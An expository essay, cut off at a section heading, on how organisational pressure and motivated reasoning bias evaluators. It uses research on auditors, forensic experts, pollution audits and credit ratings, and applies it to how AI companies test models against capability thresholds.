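# How organisational pressure shapes evaluations without explicit instructions to mislead

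## What it means for an evaluation to be biased without an order

Organisational pressure means the incentives, habits and expectations in an institution that favour one conclusion without anyone ordering it. It affects evaluators, people whose job is to judge whether something is sound, safe or true, such as auditors who sign a company's accounts, doctors who assess a treatment, engineers who certify a machine, and staff who test artificial intelligence (AI) models before release. Evaluators under this pressure can reach the answer that suits their organisation while believing they have followed the evidence.

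In an invented case, a tester at an AI company has to find out whether a new model could help an untrained person with dangerous laboratory work. Under the company's rules, a model that solves 80 or more of 100 test tasks needs stronger safeguards, which would take a month to build. On Monday, three days before the launch, the model solves 81. The tester rereads the 81 solutions, finds three that passed only because the marking was generous, stops counting them and reports a score of 78. Her manager has not mentioned the result, and she would be offended by any hint that she should lower it. Each correction is defensible, but she does not reread the 19 failures, some of which might pass on a second look.

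### Pressure, fraud, orders and honest error

The tester has not committed fraud, because fraud requires knowing that the reported conclusion is false or unsupported, and she believes her score of 78 is correct. She was not following an order either. Honest error is harder to rule out, since anyone can misjudge three tasks in a hundred. But over many cases, honest errors fall on both sides of the truth. Hers would tend in one direction, because she has a reason to recheck only when the score is above the line.

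These distinctions are less clear in practice. A manager who says everyone is hoping for a clean result is expressing a wish, which still counts as organisational pressure. If both the manager and the evaluator understand the remark as an instruction, it is an order. An evaluator may also sincerely accept a convenient interpretation and later realise it was wrong, and keeping quiet from then on is concealment.

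The economist Herbert Simon described sincere bias in 1983. He wrote that people who devote an important part of their lives to an activity come to value it more than they did before, and that most of the resulting bias "cannot be described correctly as rooted in dishonesty". *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, by Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, opens its argument with this passage and adds a distinction between visible and invisible conflicts of interest. An accounting firm that earns both audit and consulting fees from one client has a visible conflict. Loyalty to a team or a nation is an invisible one, since most people regard it as a virtue and would not think to declare it. The invented tester may have no financial stake in what happens on Thursday and still want her colleagues' work to succeed.

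AI evaluators recognise the problem in their own field. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Mother Jones in an email that it was extremely important to minimise pressure from "professional, material, or social connections" to the leading AI companies (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

### The opposite-stake test

An evaluation is biased, rather than honestly mistaken, if the same evaluator would have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence with the opposite stake. The stake is whatever the evaluator or the evaluator's organisation gains or loses by the answer. It does not include the harm that a wrong answer would do to the public. An evaluator who demands more proof of safety than of danger, because a missed danger could kill people, is not biased by this definition, since they would do the same under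 either stake.

In symbols, let P(safe | e, s) stand for the probability that an evaluator with evidence e and stake s concludes "safe". Then

bias = P(safe | e, gains from "safe") − P(safe | e, gains from "unsafe").

A difference of zero means the stake did not change the judgement, however good or bad it was. If the invented tester had worked instead for a firm that sells safeguards, she would probably have let the 81 stand, and she would have gone back to the 22 failures after a first score of 78.

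Researchers can run this test across groups by assigning the stake at random, but nobody can run it on a single evaluation, because the tester cannot go back and repeat the evaluation with a different stake. In one experiment that Chugh and colleagues recount, people randomly allied with opposite sides of a negotiation judged the same deception differently. Outside the laboratory, the test is mostly a way to examine a procedure by asking whether anyone would have rechecked, excluded or explained away a result if it had come out the other way.

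Fraud and obedience to an order also fail the test, so distinguishing them from organisational pressure takes separate evidence about what the evaluator knew and what others told her. A biased process can still produce a correct answer, and the invented model may really belong below the line. The test also applies to outside evaluators whose reputations rest on warnings about AI, because they have a stake in alarming results.

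Independence is related to freedom from bias but distinct from it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. This definition concerns the arrangements around an evaluator, whereas the opposite-stake test concerns the evaluator's conclusions. A dependent evaluator may judge fairly and an independent one may not, but dependence is a reason to check for bias.

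### How an AI company evaluates a model

Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. A third kind examines the company's safety procedures. The developer does most of this work itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that most of the evaluations were done in-house.

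A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when they appear. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in the framework, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the tests and their results. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.

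The thresholds are statements about the world. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably related to such automation. Anthropic measures the second condition by whether the pace of progress has undergone a sustained doubling attributable to AI. OpenAI grades its models "High" or "Critical" in each category. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes passages in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has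 separate chapters on these capabilities, on safeguards and on the company's internal use of the models.

The company both writes the framework and applies it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version of Anthropic's policy, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change it at any time and interprets it as a plan of action that depends on trust.

External evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims. What they can do depends on what the company gives them. For example, in its work on Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff, and added a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied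 with any particular threshold. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control of the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test depends. An external evaluator can have much design authority but little infrastructure authority. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, are a recent attempt to narrow that gap.

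A test score can't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, mostly because a test is a limited proxy for the ability that the threshold describes. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On another test, which required designing DNA fragments that evade commercial screening, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic concluded that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passed the lower weapons threshold, and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. Because Anthropic chose the cautious option here, the case illustrates that discretion makes bias possible but does not prove it.

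### Five stages of an evaluation

Any evaluation, whether of a bridge, a drug or an AI model, has five stages: choosing what to test, testing, judging, reporting and deciding. At each stage, someone acting in good faith has some freedom to choose what to do.

The choice of what to test can bias an evaluation, because a danger that nobody tests for produces no bad result. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that AI companies often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. Companies also retire tests. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, saying that recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. That is a good reason to drop a test, but as a result the most significant factor in the verdict became the experience of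 Anthropic's own staff, which outsiders cannot repeat as they can a test. The staff had used the model daily and did not find it close to replacing them.

Whoever tests a model has to choose which version to use, how many attempts to allow and what software to put around it. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between one model and the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of skill at unfamiliar puzzles: 99.9% with OpenAI's own software layer and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. Both scores are accurate. A company that wants to advertise a model's ability has a reason to look for the best settings. If the same company were testing for a dangerous ability, a low score would be more convenient, and its staff could stop tuning early without intending to deceive anyone.

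Competent evaluators can disagree about what results mean. Of three chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of the model without the usual safeguards scored within the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but bias depends on whether anyone would also have raised them against a score below that range. Anthropic did question a reassuring result in the same document, which is some evidence in its favour. When Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model at diagnosing engineering faults, the company suspected a quirk of the test because its staff found the new model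 somewhat more useful.

Evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standards govern what a report on an AI model includes or leaves out. A writer can therefore choose the comparison. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google's safety report for another model switches between two older models as the point of reference so that the new one always comes out ahead. Smaller choices are easier to miss. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A single slip of this kind could be an honest error, and only a run of slips in one direction would point to bias. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with its conclusion, that the risk was very low, only because of evidence that had appeared since.

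The last step in an evaluation is to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and what follows. The release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much room for judgement can remain even when the threshold includes a number. Anthropic judged that use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated the rate of progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. thezvi considers the verdict motivated, but the figures alone cannot establish that. The threshold requires a doubling attributable to AI, and some of the extra speed may have other causes, so Anthropic's reading is defensible. An evaluator with the opposite stake could also have defensibly used the same interval to declare the threshold crossed. A day after the release,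 Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders with good access have the same latitude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence behind that review had "multiple plausible interpretations".

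### Why the missing order matters

Small biases compound across the stages of an evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five unwelcome findings is lost at each of five stages, through a test that nobody chose, a setting that hid the problem, a doubtful interpretation, an omitted paragraph and a lenient decision. Only about 33% of the findings (0.8⁵) survive all five stages, even though no individual dropped more than a fifth of what reached them, each time for a reason that a colleague would accept.

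Responsibility is spread out in the same way. The tester supplied a measurement and left the decision to others, the manager relied on that measurement, and the executive who approved the launch saw a score of 78 against a threshold of 80. Each can truthfully deny having misled anyone, but these denials are weak evidence that the evaluation was unbiased, because people under this kind of pressure do not experience its effect as bias. Chugh and colleagues argue that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, and that because of this self-image they miss their own conflicts of interest even when they can spot the same conflict in somebody else. An evaluator who knows she was honest therefore hears a suggestion of bias as an accusation of dishonesty and rejects it.

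Written records don't reveal this kind of bias either, because dependence, unlike an order, leaves no message or witness. The scholar Meredith Whittaker, whose 2021 work Adan and colleagues cite, argued that researchers who rely on the technology industry's infrastructure face pressures that compromise their independence even without explicit censorship. An investigator who opened the file on the invented launch would find a calendar entry, a marking scheme and three well-reasoned corrections. The file would not show the 19 failures as an omission, because no rule required anyone to reread them. Prohibitions on lying to the public or on instructing evaluators would not have applied, and the tester could have signed, in good conscience, a declaration that nobody had influenced her result.

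## How a stake in the answer changes the reading of evidence

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion, usually without noticing. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of psychological experiments. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both kinds of goal influence which memories, beliefs and methods a person brings to a question, but a directional goal favours those most likely to produce the wanted answer.

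### From a wish to a conclusion

People who prefer one outcome search their memory for facts and rules that would support it. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits them to study. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues write in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that people also concentrate on new evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and often examine conflicting evidence more critically when they cannot ignore it. Finally, they draw the conclusion only if they think the resulting case would persuade a dispassionate observer.

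This last step both limits the bias and hides it. People cannot believe whatever they like, and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. But building a respectable case gives them an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda takes from earlier work. They do not realise that with a different goal they would have recalled other facts and might have justified the opposite conclusion. The room for bias therefore depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. The invented tester could get from 81 to 78 because the marking of three solutions was open to question, but she could not have got there from 95.

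More information can increase bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about a labour dispute made negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome more one-sided. A sincere effort to be accurate can also come too late. In the experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence.

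### The arithmetic of one-sided rechecking

One-sided rechecking is a form of extra scrutiny in which evaluators repeat a test only when its result is unwelcome. It raises the chance of missing a real problem. Suppose a test catches a dangerous product 80% of the time, and errors in repeated tests are independent. A single test misses the danger 20% of the time. If the company retests after a failure and accepts any clean result, the dangerous product can pass at once, with probability 0.2, or fail and then pass the retest, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The company therefore misses the danger 36% of the time, or 48.8% if it allows a second retest. In general, with a detection rate d and up to n retests, the probability of a miss is 1 − dⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 1 as n grows.

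Retesting products that fail looks responsible because it reduces false alarms about safe products. If the test wrongly fails a safe product 10% of the time, one retest of failures cuts false alarms to 1%. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Rule | Dangerous product passes | Safe product fails |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Retest a failure once, accept any pass | 36% | 1% |
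| Retest a failure up to twice, accept any pass | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Retest a pass once, accept any failure | 4% | 19% |
| Three tests, follow the majority | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A firm that sells safeguards might prefer to retest only products that pass. It would let the dangerous product through 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the company that retests failures once, although both use the same test and neither misreports a result. Following the majority of three tests reduces both kinds of error compared with a single test, but the tester has to commit to all three before seeing the first result.

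Experience tends to reinforce the bad habit of retesting only the products that fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 products are dangerous. On average, the first test fails 80 dangerous products and 990 safe ones, and one round of retests then clears 16 of the dangerous ones and 891 of the safe ones. About 98% of the failures that the tester overturned were false alarms. If she hears anything about how her products turned out, she will mostly learn that she was right to check again, even though the retests raised the number of dangerous products on the market from 20 to 36.

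The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If every run of a test shares the same blind spot, a retest will mostly repeat the first result, and the miss rate after one retest will be somewhere between 20% and 36%. The calculation also assumes that the retest is as good as the original, but it may well be worse if it consists of a hopeful person rereading a borderline answer.

### Experiments that assign the stake

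In the 1970s, critics of this research argued that apparent wishful thinking might only reflect what people already believed. An engineer whose products have been safe for twenty years has good reason to doubt a failed test, whatever she hopes for. Researchers have to assign the stake at random to separate the effect of what people want from the effect of what they already believe.

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how a stake affects the reading of evidence, using a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a car driver, based on a real case in Texas. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to negotiate a settlement while legal costs mounted. Some learned whether they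 were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the file, and the others only after making their prediction. Since everyone had a stake by the time they bargained, any difference between the groups had to come from what they knew while reading. The pairs who knew their roles in advance settled less often.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. A Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to weigh rival hypotheses, even favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success, partly because the self-serving weight people gave the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. The original experiment seems to be a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

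In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students. The plaintiffs' predictions of the award exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Among students who first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was only $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle instead of 35%. Apparently the students could see the weaknesses but had not been looking for them, and the partisan readers may have done the same. In earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

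Unlike litigants, evaluators are supposed to be neutral. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) came closer to the evaluator's position by asking people to advise one side and then judge impartially. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a confidential valuation, with extra pay for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

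Because the agents lost money when their private valuations were wrong, the gap suggests that they believed their own figures. Buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The agents had already seen their clients' valuations, so some of the gap may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. But the effect of the role remained when the researchers controlled for those valuations.

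The same work includes a test of 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. The opposite-stake test therefore gives a difference of eight percentage points, although the stakes were not exactly opposite, since an investor mainly wants the truth. The effect is modest, but the conditions made one hard to find, because the stake was imaginary, the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction over its conduct as an auditor.

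For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files in what looked like a real job. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts attended a free training course, returned about three weeks later and met a lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. On the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, whereas ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

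Only four experts guessed that the job was an experiment. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, they still thought that other people were more vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. The effect was weaker on the Static-99, a more standardised instrument, which fits Kunda's point that bias needs room for judgement. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the effect.

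Attempts to produce the same bias have not always succeeded. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge an accusation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the accuser's lawyer or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.060, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05). The choice of evidence did differ significantly (p = 0.047), because the defence's experts emphasised points against the accusation more than the experts working for the accuser's lawyer did. These two p-values are too close to support different conclusions. Two other teams had tried to create a bias using identical letters from the two sides, and only one succeeded.

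It is also unclear how much of the effect in such experiments comes from the stake alone. The lawyer in Murrie's experiment gave the experts a talk tailored to his side, and the letters in the German study set out each side's position, so the participants received arguments along with an allegiance. The experiments are still realistic, because an employee usually receives both as well.

### Asbestos X-rays and gifts to doctors

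Records from professional practice show larger differences than the experiments, but they are harder to interpret. In American asbestos lawsuits, claimants' lawyers hired specially certified readers to examine chest X-rays. For *Comparison of "B" Readers' Interpretations of Chest Radiographs for Asbestos Related Changes* (2004), Gitlin and colleagues asked six independent readers to re-read 492 of those X-rays. The original readers had reported abnormal lung tissue in 95.9% of cases, and the independent readers reported it in 4.5% of their readings.

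Honest disagreement between competent readers can't explain a gap that large. Motivated reasoning might, but so might fraud, or lawyers who kept hiring the readers who found the most disease. Studies of other experts also leave the cause open. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators and found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting scores that conveyed the lowest risk. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that we can't determine the cause of such patterns, because the experts weren't randomly assigned to a side.

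Doctors who accept gifts from drug companies tend to think that promotions influence other doctors more than themselves. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues asked hospital residents (doctors still in training) about these promotions. Of the residents, 61% said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. Some may have been right about themselves, but the two answers cannot both be accurate for the group as a whole. The pattern also appears outside medicine. Chugh and colleagues cite a series of studies in which about 85% of participants considered themselves more objective than their average peer, and still did after learning that people tend to overestimate their own objectivity.

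Sah and Loewenstein showed in 2010 how easily a justification can change a professional's view of gifts. They randomly divided 301 medical residents into three groups and asked whether accepting gifts from the industry was acceptable. In the group that answered this question first, 21.7% said yes. In the second group, which was first asked about the sacrifices residents had made for their training, 47.5% said yes. The third group was also asked whether such hardships might justify taking gifts, and 60.3% said yes. The groups differed only in these earlier questions, which gave residents a reason to feel entitled to gifts. The experiment measured opinions about gifts and did not measure prescriptions.

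### Moral seduction

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, but an auditor may serve the same client for years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term moral seduction for the gradual build-up of pressures that lead professionals to slant their conclusions without noticing. They illustrate it with a hypothetical auditor who, in the first year, lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second year the client goes slightly further. Objecting would mean questioning her decision from the year before, so she lets it pass. In the third year she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are covering up the past together. An investigator who arrives at that point may find it hard to say when sincere judgement became fraud.

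The theory also helps resolve a conflict in the evidence on accountability. In Kunda's review, people who had to justify themselves often reasoned better. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether people know what their audience wants to hear. When they don't know, they prepare for objections from any direction. An auditor who must answer to a client, or an employee who must answer to a manager, usually knows, and will tend to collect reasons for the answer the audience prefers.

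The four-year sequence is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the false accounts that were exposed when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. It combines laboratory findings on bias with older research on people's reluctance to abandon a course of action, but nobody has observed the whole sequence under controlled conditions.

Many of the accounting scholars who have challenged the theory treat bias as a choice. In their economic models, an auditor decides whether to cooperate with a dishonest client by comparing the gain with the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation. On this view, large firms should resist pressure best, since no single client matters much to them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that a partner's career can depend on one client even when the firm's survival does not, and that a distant, uncertain penalty has less influence than the immediate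 prospect of disappointing people one works with every day. Other defenders of the profession argue that an auditor who also does consulting for a client understands its business better, which may be true but does not remove the auditor's stake in the outcome.

The dispute over data is harder to settle. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite three studies in which high consulting fees appeared to bias auditors' judgement, and six works that dispute such findings. They also concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to dismiss its auditor lowers the quality of audits. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, held hearings in 2000, the industry's representatives said that nobody could point to a single audit corrupted by consulting work. The theory's defenders compare this demand to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular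 patient's cancer. The comparison is fair, but doctors established the danger of smoking with statistics across many patients, and the statistics on consulting fees conflict. The auditors' experiment of 2010 supports the claim that a client relationship affects professional judgement, but does not establish that the effect grows from year to year.

### Staff who hold shares in an AI company

AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares or options, so the people who test a model may gain from its release. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* lists conditions that worsen self-serving bias in auditing, and several of them apply to these staff. An auditor knows the people a critical report would hurt but not the investors a false one would mislead. Similarly, a tester knows the colleagues whose launch she might delay, but any victims of a missed danger would be strangers. A bad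 result also causes immediate problems, and the standards are ambiguous, as the disputes over capability thresholds show.

The effect of the shares themselves is less clear. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee were biased too, and paying agents according to their client's success made no significant difference to their private judgements. However, the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, and they stood to gain only a few dollars, so it is weak evidence about much larger shareholdings. It does suggest that working for one side can bias people who gain nothing from its success. An AI company that barred its evaluators from owning shares might therefore leave much of the bias in place.

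Shares can also give their owner a reason for caution, since a disaster could make them worthless. Suppose a tester holds shares worth $1 million, a month's delay would reduce their value by 1%, or $10,000, and the delay would remove some risk of an immediate release destroying the company. On money alone, she should prefer the delay only if that risk is above 1%. But she has to estimate the risk from the same ambiguous evidence she is supposed to judge impartially. Motivated reasoning could lower her estimate and make caution look unnecessary even from a selfish point of view.

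A survey comparing AI staff who own shares with those who don't could not establish whether owning shares changes how people read evidence. People choose their employers, and someone who considers a company reckless is less likely to apply there or to stay. Spamann (2024) reports the same objection to studies in which practising lawyers' predictions favour their own side, since the lawyers may have chosen sides they already believed in.

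The experiments described here tested students, auditors, doctors and forensic experts, but not AI evaluators. Extending the results to AI companies is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given the range of groups tested. A direct test would resemble Murrie's. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same transcripts and scores, tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a seller of safeguards had, and compare their verdicts. They could also let the evaluators choose which results to rerun. Biased evaluators would ask for a second run more often when the first score was bad for their client.

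## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A market for evaluations can become biased even if no evaluator changes a judgement. Organisations that choose their own evaluators tend to keep those who pass them and replace those who don't. Since honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, the lenient ones end up with most of the work.

Suppose that half the auditors in a region are strict and fail 40% of the factories they visit, while the other half are lenient and fail 10%. All of them are sincere, and they disagree only about borderline cases. If an authority assigned auditors at random, 25% of factories would fail each year. But if each factory keeps an auditor who passes it and otherwise picks a new one at random, strict auditors lose clients four times as fast as lenient ones. Their share of the work falls until it reaches 20%, when both groups lose the same number of clients (0.2 × 0.4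 = 0.8 × 0.1). Only 16% of factories then fail, even though every auditor still reports sincerely.

Clients can get a favourable evaluation by asking several evaluators for an opinion and using the most favourable one, a practice known in finance as rating shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models credit-rating agencies that all report honestly. The published ratings were still too high on average, because the companies issuing the securities chose which ratings investors saw. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of their ratings will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. Honest raters disagree more about complex assets, so issuers of those assets gain more by shopping.

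### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and it could lose that certification for an inaccurate report.

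Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

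The researchers and the regulator changed the system for two years at a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These independent repeats are called back-checks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

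Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. For airborne dust, the auditors had reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors reported another 29% as within them.

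The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

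Inventing a reading is fraud, so the experiment is weak evidence about sincere bias. But it does show that the same firms report differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. Rules against false reports were in force throughout but were not enough to stop false reporting.

Plants also polluted less when their auditors became more truthful. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Water pollution and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 50%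 above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

Duflo and her co-authors can't determine which part of the reform worked, because every treated plant received the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, as reported pollution at the treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend just when the bonus began. But the bonus wasn't randomly assigned, so something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have an effect of their own, since auditors working under the old system became more accurate soon after a back-check.

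The parts of the package may also depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. And if the regulator assigned auditors at too low a fee, they couldn't afford to take the samples. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the package's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might weaken over more than two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

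### Trials, factories and credit ratings

Other fields have records of many evaluations, but their funding was not randomly assigned. The best-known records are in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined studies of how funding relates to results. Manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other trials to report favourable effectiveness results and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

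The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment, so sloppy work does not explain the difference. The advantage may come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak competitor. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, which would produce a gap without any bias. The review cannot fully separate these explanations, but it found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored trials, which choosing promising drugs would not cause.

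*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that checked supplier factories for breaches of labour standards, such as excessive hours or unsafe buildings. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, or when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before. Familiarity may have made returning auditors more lenient, but the factories may also have improved between visits. The payment finding is ambiguous too, because buyers have more reason to pay for audits of factories they distrust.

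Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, since two agencies often rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

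### Industrial selection

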